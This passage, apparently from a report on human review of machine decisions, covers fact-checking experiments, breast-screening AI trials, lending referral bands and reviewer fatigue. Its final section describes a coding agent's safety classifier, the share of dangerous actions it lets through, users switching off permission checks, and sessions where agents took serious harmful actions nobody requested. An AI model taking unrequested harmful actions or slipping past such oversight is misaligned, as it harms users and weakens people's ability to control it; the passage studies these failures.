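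### When the person and the machine know the same things

The predictions were within 1.6 points for all five arrangements. The largest error was for people without the machine, who did better than predicted. The prediction for them came from V at 0.65, the share of all statements that were true. But the full set includes many statements on which the machine was confident, and these seem to have been slightly easier for people too.

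This breaks the assumption that only the average matters. In the extreme case, the person and the machine have identical information. If x is truly 0.5, neither knows anything and the person is right 50% of the time. If 0.5 is instead the average of an even mixture of certain truths and certain falsehoods, the person already knows every answer and is right 100% of the time, even though the message is the same.

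*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) and Amin and colleagues both object that the method leaves out this kind of overlap. The overlap had little effect in this experiment. If people and the machine had had identical information, people without the machine should have been right 73.5% of the time. They were right 68.9% of the time, much closer to the 67.3% that the method predicted. The overlap was small partly because GPT-4o answered from memory while most participants looked things up. A loan officer and a model that read the same file would overlap far more, so a lender should measure its officers' accuracy under the arrangement it plans to use rather than rely on V.

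### A stronger machine shrinks the middle band

Because GPT-4o was well out of date by 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, for its probabilities on 5,000 of the statements. They kept their 2024 measurement of V and calculated how each arrangement would perform with the new scores.

| Machine | Machine decides everything | Person decides everything with the exact score | Best referral rule | Share referred |
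|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The band still runs from 0.33 to 0.69, but far fewer statements fall inside it. Before rounding, the gain from referral over full automation drops from 2.3 points to 0.4. Each review also becomes less useful, because most of the remaining referrals are near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the machine. Preventing one mistake takes about 20 reviews with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol and web search.

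The stronger machine weakens the case for the third view more than the case for referral. People who saw every score were predicted to do slightly better than the machine when it was GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse when it was Sol, because they would have many more correct answers to overrule.

These figures depend on how the researchers got the scores. Sol doesn't output next-word probabilities, so they had to prompt it for a probability, and such answers tend to be round numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.5% with probabilities obtained by prompting and 73.3% with its word probabilities. Sol might therefore do better with a finer score, and the best band might hold even fewer statements. Sol could also have found the published answers through web search, but it made too many mistakes to have done so often.

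Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements where Sol disagreed with the official label, and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same share holds for all of Sol's apparent mistakes, its true error rate is 5% or 6% instead of 13.6%, though 20 statements are too few for a precise estimate. Bad labels also make a machine look overconfident when it is right, and recalibration then pulls its scores towards the middle, so some of the 13.9% may not need a reviewer.

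The estimate also assumes that people would do as well on Sol's uncertain statements as they did on GPT-4o's. This seems doubtful. GPT-4o had no internet access, so a participant with Google could often settle what it was unsure about. If Sol has already searched the web and is still unsure, a quick search by a person is less likely to help. But people in 2026 also have better tools than the participants had in 2024. Finding out which effect is larger would take a new experiment.

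### Referral from a machine that can search

A separate test at Google DeepMind suggests that people can still help a machine that searches the web. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their fact-checking model researched each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The model was right 87.7% of the time, while people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

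The researchers referred the 280 sentences on which confidence was 0.62 or lower. The model was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority of raters on 71.3%. Referring these sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. The threshold was among those that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. Referral also took five or six ratings per sentence, or roughly 50 for each mistake prevented.

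The information shown to raters made a larger difference here than in the other experiment. When raters saw the search results and quotations that the model had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing the verdict along with the model's reasoning or confidence did not reliably improve accuracy, because raters then followed the model when it was wrong. Institutions may therefore do better to show reviewers the machine's evidence but not its conclusion.

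In a later round, the raters had more practice and were individually right 82.7% of the time without help. Referral still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%, but the evidence no longer improved their judgments of the referred sentences. Raters who saw everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, now did worse than raters who saw nothing from the model.

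## Does referral raise accuracy? Evidence from medical screening

Breast screening has produced much larger tests of risk bands than fact-checking has. Screening programmes X-ray women without symptoms, and about six in every thousand turn out to have cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. If they agree that something looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

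A bad case here is a woman with cancer. Passing a woman means sending her a normal result, refusing means recalling her, and referring means having a radiologist read her scan. A false pass misses a cancer, while a false refusal causes a needless recall, which is distressing but usually much less harmful.

Because people already read every scan, the bands can determine what a radiologist sees or how many radiologists look, as well as whether a case goes to a machine or a person.

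### What each band triggers

Three large studies use the bands in different ways. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of German screening centres. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, with results from 2026.

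| Study | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Radiologists see a "normal" tag | Radiologists see no message | Radiologists get an alert if they find nothing suspicious |
| MASAI | One radiologist reads the scan | One radiologist reads it, with suspicious areas marked | Two radiologists read it, with suspicious areas marked |
| AITIC | The machine clears the scan and nobody reads it | Two radiologists read it with AI support | Same as for middle scores |

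All three studies compared their system with ordinary double reading without AI. Only AITIC let the machine decide any cases by itself. It has just one cut-off, between passing and referring, like the American mortgage scorecard that returns "Accept" or "Refer".

### PRAIM: a tag, an alert and silence in between

The software in PRAIM, made by the German company Vara, tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, but only if a radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert. For the other 42% or so, the software showed nothing, which makes it a large practical example of the neutral level in the third view.

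The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Radiologists could already see the "normal" tags in the worklist. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study.

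Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the scans so that the two groups were alike in their readers and in the share tagged normal. Before this correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. The finding that recalls didn't rise therefore depends on the statistical model. Several other ways of adjusting gave similar results, but none can replace random assignment.

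Most of the extra detection probably came from the alerts. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women, out of a total difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some of them. Showing no message for the middle band of scans may also have helped, by keeping uncertain advice away from radiologists, but the study can't show this because no group saw a message on every scan.

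Finding more cancers also isn't quite the same as being more accurate. About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Two or three years of follow-up will show whether fewer cancers appear between screenings.

The "normal" tag may also lead radiologists to miss cancers. Among the scans that the software classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, so the AI group's rate was a little over half the control group's. There were few cancers and the groups weren't randomly assigned, but the results fit the worry that a reassuring tag makes people look less carefully.

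### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI is better evidence because a computer assigned 105,934 women at random. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score for every scan, and could also see marks on suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher. They had instructions to recall women in the highest 1% unless the scan was an obvious false positive.

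Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345) than in the control group (83,231).

| Outcome in the full trial | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

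The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Interval cancers are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It did so narrowly, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

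These results call for some caution. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With interval cancers included, screening with AI found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000, which is the 80.5% in the table. Compared with screening without AI, it found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 but left only about 0.2 fewer to appear in the next two years. Random groups of this size should have started with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never.

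Early detection can still be valuable, and Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers alone. But the rise in sensitivity does not measure how many dangerous cancers would otherwise have surfaced soon.

The extra detection must have come from the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that a second reader finds another 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, so using the bands to remove that reader from nine scans in ten saved work but should have slightly lowered detection. The trial tested the bands and this support together, so it didn't measure their separate effects.

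The cut-off for a second reader also affects how much work staff must do. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that in the Capital Region of Denmark, about 70% of scans went to a single reader and reading work fell by 33.5%. Detection also improved, but the study compared women screened before and after the change, so other changes over that time may have contributed.

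### Letting the machine decide the confident cases

The idea for PRAIM came from a simulation in which the machine did decide some cases itself. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) compares three arrangements on old German scans: a radiologist alone, the machine alone with one threshold, and the same machine with two thresholds and a radiologist for the scans between them. Of the medical studies here, it comes closest to testing the third level itself.

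The test used 2,793 scans with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from two sites that had contributed no training data. The last two columns of the table below convert the results into errors per 10,000 women, assuming that 60 of them have cancer.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 8 | 656 |
| Machine with one threshold | 84.6% | 91.3% | 9 | 865 |
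| Machine with two thresholds, radiologist between them | 89.8% | 94.3% | 6 | 567 |

Referral did better than either the machine or the radiologist on both measures. No other single threshold could have matched it, because a lower one would find more cancers but raise more false alarms than the 865 in the table, and a higher one would miss more cancers than the 9.

The machine correctly cleared 63% of scans in this version, leaving roughly a third for the radiologist. Moving the two edges so that it cleared 74% raised specificity to 95.9% and kept sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's. Another setting cleared only 45% but called scans suspicious more readily. It found 93.3% of cancers, with a specificity of 91.0%.

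Several assumptions made this test easier than real screening. The comparison was with one radiologist, although German programmes use two. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer that both original readers missed didn't count against anyone. The radiologists' decisions on the middle band came from records in which they had read every scan, which may not show how they would perform on a set of difficult ones. Vara also paid for the research.

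Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, took an approach closer to the second view. Their system learned from past cases whether the machine or the clinician was more reliable at each level of the machine's score, and then relied on the better one. In a test on British breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false positives than ordinary double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. This test was also retrospective, so no clinician worked under the new arrangement.

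The machine's own uncertainty can still be useful in such a system. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) combined the first two views by adding this uncertainty to a rule that learns when to defer. In finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the new rule deferred 36% of patients and the old one 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96.

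Newer machines may change these comparisons. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study, tested Google's system on 115,973 British scans. The machine found 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are far below those in the German simulation, mainly because the British study also counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up.

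According to AuntMinnie, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists in an earlier Swedish study. If the machine is already that good, referring a middle band of cases to a person improves accuracy less, as happened when a stronger model was used for the fact-checking task.

The British researchers also ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

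### Clearing normal scans with no human reader

In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues simulated a screening pathway with two score thresholds, which the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes. The machine alone would clear women who scored below the first. Women who scored above the second would get an enhanced examination even if two radiologists had found nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, the programme would have missed none of the screen-detected cancers if nobody read the lowest-scoring 60% of scans, 0.3% if nobody read the lowest 70%, and 2.6% if nobody read the lowest 80%.

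AITIC tried this on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Two radiologists read every scan without AI. In a second process, the machine cleared scans that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because the first process covered every woman, the researchers could see which cancers the machine had wrongly cleared.

The machine cleared 19,917 scans, which reduced readings by 63.6%. The AI process found 228 cancers, 30 more than the standard process. But it also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, and this increase of about 220 recalls was too large to meet the trial's limit.

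The paired design makes it possible to separate the effect of clearing scans from the effect of the support.

| Source of the difference | Cancers gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Standard process found them, machine had cleared the scan | −11 |
| Standard process found them, radiologists with AI support missed them | −13 |
| Only radiologists with AI support found them | +54 |
| Total | +30 |

Clearing low-scoring scans without having anyone read them saved almost 40,000 readings but missed 11 cancers, about one for every 3,600 readings saved. The whole gain came from the scans that people still read. With enough radiologists, a programme could perhaps have kept that gain and avoided most of the loss by having someone read the low-scoring scans too.

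The 11 cancers are 5.6% of those found by standard reading, which is worse than the 2020 simulation suggested for a similar share of unread scans. Nine of the 11 were in women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional type of scan. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of past tomosynthesis scans in which triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The risk of clearing scans unread seems to depend on the software, the type of scan and the cut-off, so one programme's figures may not apply to another.

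PRAIM provides a second estimate. Radiologists there read every scan, but Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of the observed 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those scans unread would therefore have spared about 94 women a needless recall for each cancer missed.

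This is a good argument for letting the machine pass the clearest cases. If b is the harm of a missed cancer and a is the harm of a needless recall, clearing the tagged scans is better when b is less than about 94 times a, even before counting the radiologists' time. Some people would put b higher than that. The calculation leaves out the cancers that both the machine and the radiologists missed, but those women would have had a normal result either way.

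### Help on every case, or a division of cases

The trials suggest that AI support helps radiologists find cancer, which seems to conflict with an earlier experiment on chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess patients with and without the machine's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not on average, even though they were accurate enough to help.

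The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and double-counted evidence that both they and the machine had used. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues calculated that, unless people stopped making these mistakes, it would be best to assign each patient to either the machine or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the machine's help. This supports dividing cases between the machine and radiologists over giving radiologists the machine's advice on every case. But the division was only calculated from the experiment's data, and the radiologists never worked under it.

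The form of the help may explain some of the conflict between the studies. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists got a probability that they had to combine with their own opinion. In the mammography studies, the software also marked a place on the image for the radiologist to look at again. Online fact-checkers likewise did better with the machine's evidence than with its verdict. Mammography is also a search for something small and rare, so a second look at the right spot may help more there than a second opinion on a visible finding.

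### A comparison that would isolate the third level

None of the three large screening studies had a group that used the same software with only two levels. Each changed several things at once, such as the number of readers, the marks on the image and the instructions for high scores. Their results show that a whole system can match or beat double reading, but not how much of the benefit comes from the middle band.

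To measure the value of the middle band for referral, researchers would need to randomise scans between the best two-level rule, with the machine deciding every case, and a three-level rule that uses the same software. The value would be the difference in missed cancers and needless recalls, less the cost of the radiologists' time. In a trial of advice, a radiologist would read every scan in both groups. In one group, the radiologist would see "normal" or "suspicious" on every scan, and in the other, only on scans where the software was confident. The marks on the images would have to be the same in both groups.

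An ethics committee might refuse to let a machine make every decision. Researchers could meet this objection as AITIC did, by having two radiologists read every scan separately and recalling any woman whom either process flagged. They would also need to follow all the women for at least two years to count the cancers that neither process found.

A narrower design can isolate the effect of an alert. In GEMINI, a British study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiologists finished their normal reading before anyone saw the machine's result. If they had decided against recall but the machine recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again. Ordinary reading had missed any cancer found at that point, so we don't have to guess what the second reader would have done, as we do with PRAIM.

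A much larger British trial, EDITH, will compare two ways of using AI. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will use one AI tool and randomly assign each clinic day to ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI triage. Comparing the last two should show whether sorting scans by risk works better than using AI as the second reader for every scan. According to the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, a human expert will still read every image, so the trial won't test whether AI can safely clear scans by itself.

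## Can reviewers keep up when they get the hard cases?

Software that sorts scans changes the radiologist's job, because it determines how many scans they read and how many of those show cancer. The formulas for the two thresholds ignore this and treat the reviewer's error rates as fixed, both e (the share of good cases the reviewer refuses) and m (the share of bad cases the reviewer passes). But if a lender measures its officers' error rates before introducing referral, those rates may change afterwards. The officers may have more files to read or a longer queue, see a different share of bad applicants, or make less effort because the machine is usually right.

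The band is sensitive to such changes. In the table, m increases while the costs stay at their earlier values (a = 1, b = 9, e = 0.1, r = 0.2).

| Bad applicants the officer passes, m | Lower edge | Upper edge | Saving per review at a score of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.259 | $430 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.194 | $340 |
| 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.156 | $250 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.130 | $160 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.111 | $70 |
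| 0.678 | 0.100 | 0.100 | $0 |

At m = 0.5, the band is less than a third of its original width. It disappears when r = (1 − e − m) × ab / (a + b), here 0.2 = (0.9 − m) × 0.9, or m ≈ 0.678. A lender that didn't notice m rise from 0.2 to 0.5 would keep referring applicants with a score of 0.2, at an average cost of $1,180 per review, compared with $800 for an automatic refusal.

### More files, more mistakes

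Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, let e and m depend on the number of cases the person gets at once. They prove that the following procedure gives the best referrals for a batch:

1. Take one possible workload, w, and the reviewer's error rates at that workload.
2. For each case, calculate how much a review would save at those error rates.
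3. Refer the w cases with the largest savings and add the savings up.
4. Repeat for every possible workload and choose the one with the largest total.

Suppose 200 applicants have a score of 0.1, and the officer passes more of the bad ones as the pile grows.

| Files referred | m at this workload | Saving per file | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | $430 | $43,000 |
| 150 | 0.3 | $340 | $51,000 |
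| 200 | 0.5 | $160 | $32,000 |

Of these three workloads, 150 files is the best. Adding another 50 saves $8,000 on those files but costs $27,000 because the officer gets worse at reviewing the other 150. A lender that looked at each file separately would still refer all 200, because each review saves $160 even at that workload.

Kaza and colleagues tested the method with a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes to label objects as hostile or not, using a decision tree that catches 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others. The first experiment, which had usable data from 18 participants, measured their errors with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. The results roughly fitted a simple model in which people finish ten objects and the system labels the rest at random. In that model, going from 10 objects to 15 raises the share of hostile objects missed from 13% to about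 25%, and the false alarm rate from about 5% to 20%.

In the second experiment, 14 participants shared batches of 30 objects with a less accurate machine. Choosing referrals by expected saving led to clearly lower costs than referring seven objects at random. The random baseline ignored the machine's scores, so the experiment shows that choosing cases well helps, but it doesn't show whether varying the workload does. In simulations, a fixed workload with well-chosen cases did almost as well as a varying one, although the best workload didn't vary much in those simulations. A lender could probably get most of the benefit from a sensible daily quota of referrals.

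### A backlog raises the price of a referral

A quota doesn't help much when applications arrive in bursts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms where referred posts wait in a queue. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In the paper's model, the machine first keeps or removes each post, then decides whether to refer it. A harmful post does damage while it stays up, so a late review prevents less harm.

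The rule refers a post if the expected loss from keeping the machine's decision, multiplied by a weight, is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. The longer the queue, the larger the expected loss must be to justify another referral. Suppose each waiting file adds $5 to the lender's usual referral cost of $200. With 40 files waiting, a referral costs $400 and the band runs from 0.068 to 0.185. With 80 waiting, the band narrows to between 0.096 and 0.111. At 86 files the cost reaches $630, the most this officer's review can be worth, and the lender stops referring until the queue shortens. The lender doesn't have to forecast how many applications will arrive.

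Lykouris and Weng also object to thresholds on a post's average harmfulness. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Their average is zero, on the borderline, and the platform loses an average of 0.5 units per post whether it keeps or removes them. In a second type, 90% of posts do 10 units of good and 10% do 50 units of harm. Their average is 4 units of good, so the platform keeps them all, at an expected loss of 5 units per post. Reviewing a post of the second type is worth ten times as much, even though the average is further from the borderline.

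They prove that their rule's excess loss, compared with an ideal benchmark that has the same reviewing capacity, grows no faster than the square root of the time posts stay up. If the machine decides everything, or people review everything, the excess loss can grow in proportion to that time. The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so the model accounts for the loss from waiting but not for the effect of a long queue on reviewers' accuracy.

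A narrow band also gives the machine less to learn from. If a platform removes all posts of some type without review, it never finds out if most of them were harmless. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve one place in the queue for a post of a type the machine may be misclassifying, and reviewers see that post first.

### How common the bad cases are

Referral also changes the share of bad applicants that reviewers see. Suppose 700 of the lender's 1,000 applicants score below the band and 1% of them are bad, 250 are in the band and 10% are bad, and 50 score above it and 60% are bad. If an officer reads every file, 6.2% of the applicants they see are bad. That share rises to 10% if the machine refers only the band, and to 18% if it passes the safest 700 and refers the rest. It falls to 3.4% if the machine refuses the riskiest 50 and refers everyone else.

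People tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers. The later session was also obviously a test, but one would expect radiologists to be more careful with apparently real patients.

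A high share of bad cases can cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old screening scans, half from women with cancer. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98%. They hadn't done the original screening and couldn't see earlier images, which may explain part of the change.

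These two studies give opposite results on whether a richer mix makes review more valuable. The maximum value of a review depends on 1 − e − m, which rose from 0.50 to 0.61 in the first study and fell from 0.59 to 0.48 in the second. In both, misses fell and false alarms rose, although the rise in false alarms in the first could be chance. An officer who sees a higher share of bad applicants may likewise become stricter, which would move the band towards higher scores. The lender should measure e and m on the mix that referral produces.

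Researchers are still studying why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether their thoughts had drifted. The T was present in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for others. Most of the extra misses in the 10% group seemed to come from mind wandering. If the same is true of professionals, shorter sessions may work better than instructions to look more carefully.

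### Less effort when the machine is usually right

Reviewers may also decide that a careful look isn't worth the effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a recruiter who can either spend effort C to judge an applicant correctly or simply follow the machine. The recruiter makes the effort only if the probability that the applicant is good, given the machine's output, is between C and 1 − C. If a careful look counts as 0.2 of a mistake, those limits are 0.2 and 0.8, so the recruiter has their own middle band of applicants to check. A more accurate machine gives more extreme probabilities, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants. In this model, the recruiter makes some mistakes with a fairly good machine but none with a useless one, because they check everyone, or with a perfect one, because they don't need to check anyone.

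Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Some recruiters worked without a machine. The others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The analysis used each recruiter's last 32 decisions and left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Machine's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per applicant |
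|---|---|---|
| No machine | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

This experiment is weak evidence that better AI makes people decide worse, though people often cite it for that claim. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% machines could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, they did better with the less accurate machine, with borderline significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The difference in time is much clearer, although recruiters opened about the same number of sections of each application with both machines.

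Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the 85% machine would have done far better without its recruiters. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the instructions described the better machine more favourably, so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect machine were right only 85% of the time because they kept overruling it, and in this experiment unjustified overruling did more damage than inattention.

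The machine's effect on reviewers' effort still matters for referral. The fact-checkers in the earlier experiment also spent less time on statements when the machine was nearly certain, but a referral rule doesn't send people those statements. The risk of reduced effort is greater when reviewers know that the machine is usually right about the cases they do get. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. In *Who Should Do What?*, a coordinator assigns each task to the AI, a person, or the AI with human review, taking into account how the person's effort changes.

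Replacing the reviewer with another machine doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models checked another's drafts and could look up as many as nine lines. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine, and it switched from none to nine when the stated error rate was somewhere between 2% and 5%. A small improvement in the drafts could therefore lead the model to stop checking them.

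### AI agents that act, ask or stop

AI agents that write and run software raise all these problems at once. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, nearly all of them harmless, and the reviewer is the user, a programmer who wants to get on with the work. Passing an action means letting it run, refusing means blocking it, and referring means asking the user.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier, a second model that evaluates the agent's actions, makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

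| Action or event | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | The action runs |
| Editing files inside the project | The action runs |
| Shell commands, web requests, changes elsewhere | The classifier passes or blocks the action |
| Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session | The user takes over approvals |
| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier should never approve it |

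The user can still do an action in the last row themselves or switch to another mode. After an ordinary block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. Unlike with a middle band of risk scores, a single doubtful action doesn't automatically go to a person, but repeated blocks do because they suggest that something is wrong with the whole session.

The classifier has its own referral step, in which a fast filter passes most actions and sends the suspicious ones to a slower stage that reasons about them. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together stopped 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier saw the danger but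 wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

When Claude Code asks for approval, users say yes 97% of the time. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Rejecting a plan may often mean asking for changes, but people seem to engage more with a few substantial questions than with many small ones. Many users have also removed the middle level, where a person decides. By June 2026, about half of those active in the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

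Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so asking them about everything it passed would have added very little. Their miss rate, m, was 0.864, far above the 0.678 at which the lender's band disappears.

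These testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers run its agent for longer. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions may not be typical. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and describes the classifier as arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully.

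Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell, and the agents' changes hadn't become smaller. Reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but the data also fit a gradual loss of attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described both. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake, and one noticed a lapse in their own checking only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

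### Keeping reviewers accurate

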